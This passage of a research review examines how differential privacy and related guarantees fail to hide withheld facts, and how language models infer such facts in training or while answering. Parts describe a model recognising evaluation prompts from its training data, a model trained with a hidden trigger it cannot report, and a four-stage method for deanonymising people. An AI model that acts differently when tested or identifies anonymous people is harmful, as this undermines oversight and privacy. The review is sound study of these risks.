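Dwork's response was to promise something else. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any output by at most a set factor. Formally, a randomised procedure K is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ by one record and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

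A smaller ε gives a stricter guarantee. When ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so one person's record can make any output at most 10.5% more likely.

The usual method is to add random noise. To publish the number of people with an illness at ε = 0.1, a statistician can add or subtract a random number, typically about 10. This obscures whether any particular person is in the count but barely changes a count of 50,000.

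Differential privacy does not protect Terry Gross's height, because the Lithuanian average is nearly the same with or without her record. Dwork and Naor accept that a bad disclosure can still happen, but they write that her data won't cause it and that she couldn't have prevented it by staying out of the database.

The guarantee also does not protect general facts. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a PhD thesis, gives an example in which a hidden number is either +1 or −1 and every record equals that number plus a small random error. Once the number is fixed, no single record has much effect on the average of a large database, but the average reveals the hidden number almost with certainty. If the records are documents and the hidden number is a withheld fact, protecting each document does not protect the fact.

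Researchers have argued for years about whether correlated data undermine differential privacy. The thesis discusses one proposed resolution, which reads the guarantee as a causal claim that changing one record while leaving the others alone has little effect on the output. This holds however strongly the records are correlated, but it doesn't limit what an observer can infer about one record from the rest.

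### A fact spread over many documents

A developer could apply differential privacy to an oracle's training by treating each document as a record. The guarantee also covers groups of records, but it weakens quickly as the group grows. If each record can change the probability of an output by a factor of at most e^ε, then c records together can change it by a factor of up to e^(cε).

Suppose that 100 documents exist only because a withheld fact is true, but none of them states it. If ε is 0.1 per document and leakage reaches the limit, the documents together could shift an observer's odds on the fact by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000.

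| Documents | Largest change in the odds | Starting from a 50% chance | Starting from a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 2.7 times | 73% | 0.27% |
| 50 | 148 times | 99.3% | 13% |
| 100 | 22,026 times | 99.995% | 96% |

The limit is even looser if the fact changes what the 100 documents contain but not whether they exist. Under this definition, replacing a document counts as removing one and adding another, so the factor becomes e^20, about 485 million. These are worst cases, and a particular training method may leak far less.

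The developer could treat the 100 documents as a single record by reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 for each. The typical noise in a published count would then grow from 10 to 1,000. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) describes this approach as effective but says that the noise becomes unmanageable as groups grow. The developer would also have to know the group's size, which is difficult when the documents never mention the fact. A law of chemistry may have influenced a million documents, and giving that whole group the same protection would require an ε of one ten-millionth.

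Dwork and Naor expected the guarantee to weaken for large groups. They wanted to publish information about large groups while protecting individuals, so a method that concealed everything a million records had in common would have been useless to them.

Checking documents one at a time can also be misleading. The thesis examines a definition by Bassily and colleagues that treats a release as private if someone without a given record could have produced nearly the same output. If every record has an exact duplicate, publishing the entire database passes this test, because anyone can fill in the missing record from its copy. Similarly, a developer might delete each document in turn, restoring it before deleting the next, and find that the oracle's answers stay the same. The developer could then conclude that no document reveals the withheld fact when many do.

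### Guarantees that allow for correlated records

Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016), in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, ask how much differential privacy limits inference when records are correlated. Their measure, inferential privacy, is much closer to Dalenius's goal than differential privacy is. A release has ν-inferential privacy if it never changes the odds between two possible values of a person's data by more than a factor of e^ν.

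If all the records are independent, ν is equal to ε. If the database contains identical twins whose records always match, ν can be 2ε, and with n identical people it can be nε. In between, Ghosh and Kleinberg add up the influence of all the other records on each one. The influence of one record on another is half the natural logarithm of the largest factor by which changing the first can alter the probability of some value of the second, with the rest held fixed. If the total influence on every record is at most 1 − δ, then

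ν ≤ 2ε/δ

At ε = 0.1, a total influence of 0.5 limits the change in the odds to a factor of 1.5. An influence of 0.9 allows a factor of 7.4, and 0.99 allows 485 million. Above 1 the theorem gives no limit. Ghosh and Kleinberg show that the same mathematics describes certain models of magnets, where a small change in temperature can abruptly change the behaviour of the whole material. Similarly, a slight increase in correlation can cause a sudden loss of privacy. For yes-or-no data with a strong form of positive correlation, the worst case is an ordinary kind of release, publishing the sum of the data with standard noise.

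Many realistic examples don't meet the condition. In the earlier skin cream example, buying the cream has an influence of about 0.78 on the illness. Two independent products like it have a combined influence of 1.67. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a database containing the illness and both purchases, even though the two purchases raise the probability of illness only to 50%. A withheld fact with hundreds of weak clues would miss the condition by much more.

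Kifer and Machanavajjhala proposed another repair, called Pufferfish privacy, which requires the designer to state the assumptions. The designer lists the secrets, the pairs of secrets that an observer must not be able to distinguish, such as "the cook was ill" and "the cook was not ill", and every probability distribution that might plausibly have produced the data. Under each distribution, the probability of any output given one secret in a pair must be within a factor of e^ε of its probability given the other. Seeing the output then changes the odds between the two secrets by at most that factor for an observer whose beliefs match one of the distributions.

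Pufferfish protects only the listed secrets, so it can permit more accurate answers about everything else. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) presents the first method that works for any choice of secrets and distributions, a faster version tested on time series, and a proof that the guarantee is somewhat robust to observers with different beliefs. One variant, attribute privacy, protects how a sensitive characteristic is distributed across a dataset. This is closer to an oracle's problem than ordinary differential privacy is, because the secret is a property of the whole dataset.

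Pufferfish can fail if the designer's list omits the distribution that produced the data. If the list includes every possible distribution, the no-free-lunch theorem applies again and the method cannot release anything useful. The method is therefore most promising for data whose origins people understand, such as readings from a familiar type of sensor, and much less promising for text from across the internet.

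### Useful releases that leak nothing

Pufferfish and inferential privacy both allow a small amount of leakage. A release has perfect privacy if it has zero mutual information with the private fact but still contains some information about the data.

Rassouli and Gündüz (2017) use an exact condition for perfect privacy in *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation*. Each value the data can take has a column of numbers, which are the probabilities of the private fact's values given that value. Perfect privacy is possible if and only if the columns are linearly dependent, meaning at least one is a weighted sum of the others. This is always true when the data can take more values than the private fact can.

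One of their numerical examples could describe four clinics, A to D, which treat a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth of all patients. A certain illness affects 30% of patients at A, 80% at B, 50% at C and 40% at D, so naming a patient's clinic would give information about how likely the patient is to have it. The publisher instead releases one of three messages, chosen partly at random.

| Message | How often the publisher sends it | Likely clinic | Chance of illness |
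|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.8% | A (67.5%) or B (32.5%) | 46.25% |
| 2 | 15.4% | A (18.75%) or C (81.25%) | 46.25% |
| 3 | 14.8% | B (15.6%) or D (84.4%) | 46.25% |

The chance of illness among all patients is also 46.25%, so the message reveals nothing about whether someone is ill. It still supplies 0.91 of the 1.75 bits needed to identify the clinic. *Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (2017) contains an equivalent condition and adds that the protection holds under any measure of privacy, because the message and the secret are statistically independent.

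Auxiliary information can undo this, because the publisher designed the messages for an observer who knew nothing about patients' habits. Suppose an observer knows that a patient never goes to clinic B. Before any message, that patient's chance of illness is 35%. To this observer, message 1 must mean clinic A, which lowers the chance to 30%, while message 2 raises it to 46.25%.

The publisher also needs to know the exact relationship between the data and the secret. Even then, some relationships rule out perfect privacy. Rassouli and Gündüz prove that if the data and the secret are correlated quantities that jointly follow a bell curve, a publisher who sees only the data can't release anything useful without leaking some information about the secret, while a publisher who also sees the secret can. This might help a developer who knows the withheld fact, but only if the developer also knows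 how the fact relates to everything else in the data.

A release may also reveal information without revealing what people want to know. *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (2026) therefore measures a release's usefulness by how much it reveals about a separate variable that users care about, while limiting the release's size. Raising that limit beyond a certain point doesn't make the release more useful, because only the privacy requirement still restricts its usefulness.

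### Whether learning a general truth is a breach

Many privacy researchers think Dalenius's goal is the wrong one. Ten experts, including Dwork and Naor, argued this in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021). Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who hears that a 40-year-old man smokes can conclude that he has a raised risk, even if the studies were done before he was born. The experts write that calling this a violation of his privacy would "define science to be a privacy attack". *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) makes the same criticism of comparing what an observer knows before and after a release, because that comparison counts every new piece of general knowledge as a breach.

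The ten experts were responding to a study of the US Census Bureau's plan to protect the 2020 census with differential privacy. Kenny and colleagues predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and locations. The predictions were about as accurate with differentially private census data as with the 2010 data, and the researchers took this as a sign of weak protection. The experts replied that the system had worked as intended, because it preserved the statistical relationship between surnames, places and ethnicity while protecting each person's census response.

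This is a strong argument about what a census office owes its respondents. They want to know whether answering will harm them, and differential privacy addresses that concern directly. It would also help developers who want to stop an oracle from revealing the contents of one person's medical file.

The argument is weaker when the aim is to keep a fact unknown. If developers don't want an oracle to infer someone's illness, it makes no difference whether the oracle used that person's record or combined a general medical pattern with a shopping list. In hazardous science, the fact they want to withhold is itself a general truth. Dalenius's goal is too strict as a definition of privacy, but it is close to what developers want in these cases.

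The objection is right that an oracle that couldn't learn any general truths would be useless. So its developers want it to learn that smoking causes cancer, but not how to make a nerve agent. Differential privacy can't make this distinction, because it limits each document's influence regardless of which general truths the documents support.

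## How language models learn withheld facts in training

The impossibility proofs allow for an observer who draws every conclusion the data support, but language models miss some of them. Training improves a model only at predicting text, so researchers need experiments to find out when it also leads the model to infer facts that no document states. In experiments so far, models have inferred such facts mainly when many documents pointed to something that earlier training had covered, and they have often failed to combine just two facts.

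### How training combines documents

During training, a model predicts each piece of text in a document from the text before it. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. It never compares documents directly, but the adjustments from all of them accumulate in the same weights. If representing a certain fact would make a thousand documents easier to predict, a thousand small adjustments may move the weights roughly toward representing it, while adjustments that suit only one document tend to cancel out. The model can then end up representing the fact even though no document states it.

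When a model uses a conclusion it learned during training, researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the evidence for the conclusion is not in the prompt. It is hard to monitor because the model can use a conclusion stored in its weights without stating it.

### The unnamed city

Treutlein and colleagues ran the founding experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They wanted to know whether a model could recover dangerous knowledge after developers had deleted every explicit statement of it, and they tested this with harmless facts instead.

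The set-up has a hidden fact z, training documents d₁, …, dₙ drawn from a distribution φ_T(z), and evaluation questions drawn from another, φ_E(z). Both distributions depend on z, but the questions look nothing like the documents, and the prompt contains none of the documents when the model answers. A model can therefore do well only if it inferred z from the documents during training.

In the best-known task, the hidden fact is the identity of a city. The researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller dataset. This dataset gave distances and compass directions between the coded cities and known ones. One document might give the distance from City 50337 to Santiago as 11,800 kilometres. The researchers produced ten models this way, varying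 the code names, wording and order of documents each time.

To rule out shortcuts, the researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres from the coded one. They also added a random error of up to 200 kilometres to each distance and rounded the result to the nearest hundred, so that a model could not match it to a memorised figure.

Each coded city had 5,045 training examples, but these covered only 1,009 distinct comparisons, each phrased in five ways. The researchers compared the city with 500 known cities by both distance and direction, then added nine comparisons with other coded cities. Three exact distances are normally enough to fix a point on a globe, so the data contained far more information than was needed to locate the city. The experiment tested whether the model would learn the city's location from this data through fine-tuning.

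When asked which city a code name stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. When asked to choose a common local food from five options, with the wrong ones taken from neighbouring countries, they assigned the right one an average probability of 57%. The fine-tuning data never mentioned food, so the models had to combine the city's location with knowledge from earlier training.

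A model might output "Paris" often just because Paris is famous. The researchers' baseline for open questions was therefore how often a model gave the same answer when they asked about the other coded cities. A model that named one of the five cities at random would score 20% on this baseline. For multiple-choice questions, the baseline was GPT-3.5 without the fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models consistently beat both baselines.

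The models failed on less famous places. When Ankara was the coded city, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even when given distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The researchers chose large, well-known cities for this reason, so the 56% applies to answers the model was already likely to give. In Bayesian terms, the model had a strong prior for Istanbul and gave the clues too little weight. An obscure or surprising withheld fact would presumably be harder to infer.

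### Coins, functions and hidden variables

Treutlein and colleagues designed four other tasks, in which the hidden facts were mathematical.

| Hidden fact | Training documents | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| How biased a coin is | Single coin tosses | Usually right about the direction of the bias, poor on its exact size |
| What a function does | Single inputs with their outputs | Right for most simple functions, weak on complex ones |
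| Which two of five functions are in use | Three inputs and outputs from one of the two, with no function named | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Which variables are 0 and which are 1 | Whether the sum of several variables is odd or even | 80% average probability on the right values |

The coin task shows that a model can combine very weak clues. A guesser needs at least 122 tosses to tell, nine times out of ten, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. When asked to choose between the two figures, every model favoured 80%, but models trained on an 80% coin favoured it more strongly. By comparing the probabilities the models assigned to the two answers, the researchers correctly classified 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

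The ability was erratic in the function task. GPT-3.5 correctly defined x − 1 about 65% of the time, but for x + 5 it tended to answer x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3. In a separate run, it succeeded with x + 883. The researchers considered several explanations, including chance and the random names they had given the functions, but could not determine which was right. A developer who tested the model only on x + 5 would have wrongly concluded that it could not infer functions.

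GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models. On three of them, it was no better at predicting new examples like those in the training data, so its advantage on those three did not come simply from fitting the data more closely. This suggests that stronger models are better at inferring withheld facts, but the evidence comes from only two models, both now old, and OpenAI had not disclosed their architecture or fine-tuning method.

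Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training documents in GPT-3.5's prompt, without letting it write out its reasoning. It did no better than the baseline on the tasks about cities, coins and hidden variables. This suggests that the fine-tuned models inferred the facts during training. If GPT-3.5 could not identify a city from 200 clues in its prompt, the fine-tuned models are unlikely to have identified it by recalling memorised clues as they answered. However, the comparison is not a fair test of which method works better, because the fine-tuned models saw up to 32,000 relevant examples and the researchers chose the tasks to demonstrate learning by fine-tuning.

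The conditions were also much more favourable than a developer would meet in practice. Every document in the city experiment was a clue, and a fifth of them concerned the same city. Clues about the same city shared a code name, and every prompt explained that such codes stood for real cities. In pretraining, the first phase in which a model learns from general text, clues to a withheld fact would be rare, varied and unlabelled. When another task left two functions unnamed, the models performed poorly. The researchers thought that the models of the time were unlikely to make the far more complex inferences that matter for safety. But they pointed out that the variety of pretraining data might make inference easier. Their experiments cannot show whether this benefit would outweigh the difficulty of learning from rare, unlabelled clues.

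### Two facts that models fail to combine

*Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports nearly the opposite result. The researchers invented people with names such as "XenoGlimmer", gave them birth years between 1991 and 2010, and fine-tuned models on pairs of facts that together imply a third. For example, they taught a model one person's birth year and that XenoGlimmer was born in the same year, then asked it when XenoGlimmer was born. They trained each model until it could recall more than 90% of the individual facts.

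| Facts learned | Question | Guessing | Facts learned in training | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people's birth years | Are they the same? | 50% | 50.8% | 100% |
| One birth year, and that a second person shares it | When was the second person born? | 5% | 5.0% | 100% |
| That one person shares a birth year with each of two others | Do those two share a birth year? | 50% | 50.5% | 89.3% |

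These figures are for LLaMA2-13B-Chat, and four other models had similar scores. Placing both facts in the same training text raised the scores by no more than two points. Training on worked examples of the same kind of inference also helped little.

The two experiments differ in whether the inference helped the model predict its training documents. Representing City 50337 as Paris improved predictions on thousands of documents, so training reinforced that representation. Hu's models could predict every training document by memorising each fact separately, and working out XenoGlimmer's birth year would not have improved those predictions. The model had also already learned a lot about Paris, while XenoGlimmer was connected only to other invented people. These differences probably explain much of the disagreement between the results, although neither experiment varied them one at a time.

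None of Hu's models had more than 13 billion parameters. Larger models might have done better, but later work suggests that size alone does not solve the problem. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with written reasoning switched off. With the facts in the prompt, they followed chains of up to three facts at least 94% of the time. From memory, they followed chains of two only 37% to 64% of the time, and chains of four or more at most 12% of the time, although they knew every fact involved. Twelve other models, with up to 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same pattern in a related test on artificial networks. If training had already combined these facts, the models would not have needed to combine them while answering.

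The failure often happens partway through the network, which processes text in a series of layers. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), several studies found that early layers retrieve the linking fact correctly but later layers do not use it.

A model can also lose the ability to make an inference as training continues. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained networks on invented facts and asked questions that required combining them in new ways. A standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, answered almost none. Two versions of a modified design answered nearly all of the questions when trained to predict only the answers. When training covered every word, as it does for ordinary language models, the modified design's accuracy rose and then declined, although the network could still recall both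 of the facts it needed to combine. A test on one saved version of a model may therefore be weak evidence about earlier or later versions from the same training run.

Some facts leave too little evidence for any model to infer them. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes a test with the Gene Ontology, a catalogue that assigns an identification number to each kind of gene function. After fine-tuning on some of these numbers, a model seldom produced the ones the researchers had left out, and almost never did so for the 338 functions about which it had shown no earlier knowledge. The numbers are close to arbitrary, like the passcode discussed earlier, so knowing some of them helps little in guessing the rest. The few successes probably came from text the model had memorised before the fine-tuning.

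### Recognising something from its description

In other cases, the description is in the training data and the matching evidence is in the prompt. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested whether models could connect the two. Abduction means inferring the most likely explanation for an observation, such as concluding from a wet lawn that it rained.

Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin replies in German, Albatross answers only yes or no and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of these behaviours. The researchers then gave the model a prompt containing sample replies in one chatbot's style, as if the model had written them, and asked the model for its name.

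GPT-4o became more likely to call itself Pangolin after seeing replies in German. It mostly failed to name the other two chatbots, and seeing words that began with vowels even made it less likely to answer "Axolotl". GPT-4o mini struggled with all three. Both models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot. However, describing the behaviour is weaker evidence of inference from training data, since a model could read the behaviour from the prompt.

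In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o in stages on replies with an increasing share of words that began with vowels. A model that had first learned the description of Axolotl displayed the behaviour more strongly than one that had not, so the earlier training had changed what it learned from the later examples.

This type of inference matters most for facts about an oracle's own situation. If the training text describes how a test works, a prompt from that test could be enough for the oracle to recognise it. GPT-4o's success with Pangolin shows that such recognition is possible, but it succeeded with only one of three chatbots, so it did not do this reliably.

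### What changes inside the model

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for the change in the network that makes these inferences possible. They repeated the city and function tasks on Google's open model Gemma 3 12B, along with a task in which a model learns to choose risky or safe options and then has to describe its own attitude to risk.

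They fine-tuned with LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small addition to them. For a matrix of weights W₀, the new matrix is

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where α sets the size of the addition, and B and A are two narrow matrices whose shared dimension r, the rank, limits how complex it can be.

The effect of even this small addition was simpler than it could have been. It changed the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) along almost the same line at every position the researchers checked, even in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Adding a single fixed vector, known as a steering vector, to the activations could therefore have roughly the same effect. When the researchers trained steering vectors directly, these worked as well as LoRA or better on the risk, city and function tasks.

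Their explanation is that the original model already represents concepts such as Paris, and other parts of the network use them to answer questions about countries or food. Fine-tuning only has to connect the code name to the existing concept. This would explain how a model fine-tuned only on distances and directions can answer a question about local food.

Some of the researchers' results are harder to explain. If "City 12345" stands for London, an obvious way to build a steering vector is to subtract the activations for "City 12345" from those for "London". This vector works in the early layers, but the trained vectors are very different from it and from one another. Applying LoRA to all layers produced almost no correct inferences in the city and function tasks, while applying it to one well-chosen layer often worked. The researchers also trained a model to take risks only when a trigger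 appeared in the prompt. It learned the behaviour but could not report that it had a trigger.

If the explanation is right, a developer should worry most about withheld facts that link something to a familiar concept, such as which disease a person has. By contrast, the model would have to assemble a new laboratory procedure from many parts, and the steering-vector experiments provide no evidence that training does this.

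Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, show that the same process produces false conclusions. They fine-tuned five models on text about invented people that included where everyone lived but only some people's languages. The models correctly inferred that the Paris residents whose language was withheld spoke French. When the researchers instead paired countries with programming languages, several models also learned the made-up rule, sometimes from only four examples per pair.

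The models learned the false rules less consistently than the true one. The researchers ranked ten possible answers by the probability each model gave them, with 0 as the top position. For the true pairing of cities and languages, the right answer had an average rank between 0 and 0.13. For the false pairing of countries and programming languages, its average rank ranged from 0.15 for OLMo-7B to 3.63 for Qwen-2-7B. A model that put the five programming languages first, but in random order, would average 2, so Qwen-2-7B had apparently not learned the rule.

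Huang and colleagues analysed this behaviour mathematically in a single-layer network. Of the weights that fit the training data, the standard training method tends towards those with the smallest nuclear norm, a rough measure of how many independent patterns a matrix contains. One rule linking Paris to French requires fewer patterns than a separate entry for every Parisian, so the network learns the rule and applies it to Parisians whose language is missing from the training data. This happens only if the network stores two of its matrices, W_O and W_V, separately. When the researchers merged them into one, the network still fitted the training data but could not make the inference.

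Language models learn correlations in training whether or not they reflect a real connection, so the conclusions they draw can be false. These false conclusions make inferential leakage harder to detect, because an outsider who does not know the withheld fact cannot tell from a confident answer whether the model has inferred it correctly.

### Traits hidden in number sequences

Data can also carry information that no human reader would notice. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest without showing it the instruction. Afterwards, the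 student is more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

The original filter was fairly strict, removing between 23% and 38% of the number data according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). Cloud and colleagues also passed on traits through code and written reasoning.

The effect depends on how closely the two models are related. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the student inherits the trait as long as both models share a base model, meaning the same starting weights. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) makes the weaker claim that the effect is most consistent when the models share a base. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers a reason. Loving cats slightly shifts which numbers the teacher picks, and the shift depends on accidental details of the teacher's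 network. Only a student with the same details can recover the trait from the shift.

The data-processing inequality implies that the numbers carry information about the trait. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) traces much of this information to how often the teacher uses each number. In small Pythia models, replacing every number with a random draw from the teacher's distribution of first numbers preserved 40% to 92% of the effect. This is hard to reconcile with the original finding that shuffling the numbers destroys the effect, but differences between the models may explain the discrepancy.

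Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt. At the best LoRA rank, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but it was 12.9% when they left out the system prompt at test time. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA, and they found none in Llama 3.1. But Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose the service's method, so it is unclear whether LoRA is responsible there too.

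Most of these experiments concern preferences, and the transfer between models is imprecise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can acquire a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that a student of an owl-loving teacher may have acquired only the concept of owls, not the liking for them. Whether a specific fact, such as a chemical formula, could pass through unrelated data in the same way is a separate question. Still, a developer who trains an oracle on the output of a closely related model cannot assume that removing every mention of a subject removes all information about it.

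### Broad conclusions from narrow facts

A model can also infer from its training data what kind of person would have written it. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to give 19th-century names for birds began to behave as if they were living in the 19th century, as Terry (2026) recounts in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*.

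*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a similar case. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to match numbers with places. For example, it was trained to answer "Danzig" when asked for a place related to the number 91. The data contained no political text, but the model began to bring up German nationalism and the history of the imperial and Nazi eras without being asked.

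Each of these answers is harmless and reveals little by itself. Danzig, for example, is the German name for Gdańsk, and many people might use it once. But someone who gives such answers every time is much more likely to have a particular outlook, just as the skin cream and the other purchases revealed more together than separately.

Developers cannot easily predict what a model will conclude. Terry fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to favour sports teams from coastal American states and another to favour teams from the South, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both copies' political answers changed in similar ways, with no clear lean in either direction. Both occasionally rated their support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, whereas the original model almost always answered 9. Terry suggests that the copies may have learned to state opinions, or may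 simply have become less coherent. In either case, they had not inferred a region's politics from its teams.

The strength of such effects may be easier to predict than their content. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how often fine-tuned models showed a new behaviour inside the subject they had trained on and outside it. If p_in and p_out are these two rates, then approximately

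Φ⁻¹(p_out) = a + b Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding position on a bell curve. The constants a and b were surprisingly similar for Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. Changing the length or speed of training mostly reduced the spread by weakening what the model learned in the first place. Fine-tuning only the later layers worked better for unsafe behaviour, because the model still learned the narrow behaviour but showed less of it elsewhere. To use the formula, however, a developer must already know which behaviour to measure, and nothing in a list of birds or cities says what that is.

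## How language models infer withheld facts while answering

A model can also infer a withheld fact from clues in the prompt or search results while answering a question. Most measurements of this ability involve personal facts, such as where someone lives or who wrote an anonymous post. Language models often infer these facts when they have plenty of text about a person, but they do much worse when the clues are few and the person may not be in the data.

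### From a clue to a name

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Reddit user who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" at an intersection on the way to work. GPT-4 inferred that the user came from Melbourne, where drivers use this unusual manoeuvre. The comment named no city, and the training data did not need to mention the user, only Melbourne's traffic rules.

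Identifying a person from many such clues takes roughly four stages. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) separated these stages in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* to measure what each contributes. A model first picks out details that distinguish the writer from other people, then lists candidates who might fit. It compares these candidates with the clues, giving more weight to details that few people share because their likelihood ratios are higher. Finally, it gives a confidence level for the best match or names no one.

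Attempts to identify an anonymous person often fail because the right person is never among the candidates. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) asked models with web search to identify the people in anonymous interviews. Even for the best model, the right name appeared in the search results for only 53.3% of the interviews. When it appeared, the models gave the right answer 91.2% of the time.

Models may also settle on a candidate too early. *GeoAgent* (2026) describes models that look around a street scene and guess its location. In rounds that ended with a wrong guess, further looking had barely brought the model closer to the right location, which the researchers interpret as confirmation bias. But sorting the rounds by outcome exaggerates this effect, because rounds in which further looking helped were more likely to end with a correct guess.

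### Personal details in Reddit comments

Staab and colleagues collected 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. They read the comments and recorded whatever they could infer about each user's age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They kept the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" of, then gave nine language models the same comments.

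GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). Its 86.2% on location is arguably the most impressive result, because it had to name the place without a list of options, whereas random guessing would get sex right about half the time. The researchers had used web search and the forums' names to work out the labels. GPT-4 had neither, but it still inferred many of the 51 labels that the researchers could only work out from a forum's name.

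However, nobody asked the Reddit users whether the labels were true. The 85.5% measures agreement with careful human readers, who could have made the same mistakes as the model. It also excludes facts the readers could not infer, so the experiment cannot show whether GPT-4 finds things that people miss.

The researchers then used a commercial tool to mask places, names, organisations, dates, ages and sums of money. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. For the five attributes the tool was meant to protect, the effect of masking depended on how hard the researchers had found each label to infer.

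| Difficulty for human readers | Accuracy on original text | Accuracy on masked text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Masking worked best on facts people had stated outright. It was less effective when the evidence was a regional phrase or a local habit, which the tool did not recognise as personal information. Protection rose at level 4, which fits this explanation, because those labels often depended on looking up something with a name, such as a local event, and the tool could mask the name. The last row is much less reliable than the others. Its percentages imply the group had only 13 labels, so the drop represents a single answer.

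### Putting a name to anonymous text

A few attributes together can be enough to identify someone, for example by supplying the 28.2 bits needed to single out one American. Researchers knew this long before language models existed, and in a famous case they matched film ratings that Netflix had published without names to public reviews. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the matching step with language-model agents, which can open files and run code. They gave each agent 1,000 anonymous rating histories and a few ratings from one of them, with some scores and dates altered.

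A random guess would be right 0.1% of the time. GPT-5's advantage was largest with only two ratings, when it found the right history in 79.2% of cases, compared with 56% to 60% for the older statistical method and 53.3% for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, both models and the older method were right at least 97% of the time.

Ordinary writing is harder to match because it has no columns of films and scores. Lermen and colleagues took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed names and links from the forum accounts and asked their system to find the right account among about 89,000. The researchers knew the correct answers from the original links.

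They report recall at a chosen level of precision. Recall is the share of findable people whom the system correctly identifies, and precision is the share of its answers that are correct.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, adapted from the Netflix case | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Most similar profile, by text comparison | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Text comparison, then a reasoning model | 54.2% | 45.1% |

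The reasoning model made the biggest difference when the researchers required near-certainty. People who publicly link their accounts are not trying to hide, so the system would probably find fewer of the people who are trying to. The amount of text also matters. When the researchers matched Reddit users by the films they discussed in different forums, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for users with one film in common and 48.1% for those with ten or more.

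In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with people who were meant to be anonymous, including 125 scientists. Researchers have used these interviews to test whether language models can identify the participants. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published works. Lermen and colleagues' agent proposed names for 11 of 33 scientists, and the researchers judged nine to be correct. In the full set, Wen and Li verified 43 matches, while *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) counts 53 interviews as identifiable. All these figures depend on the researchers' judgement of public evidence, because the dataset does not include the true identities.

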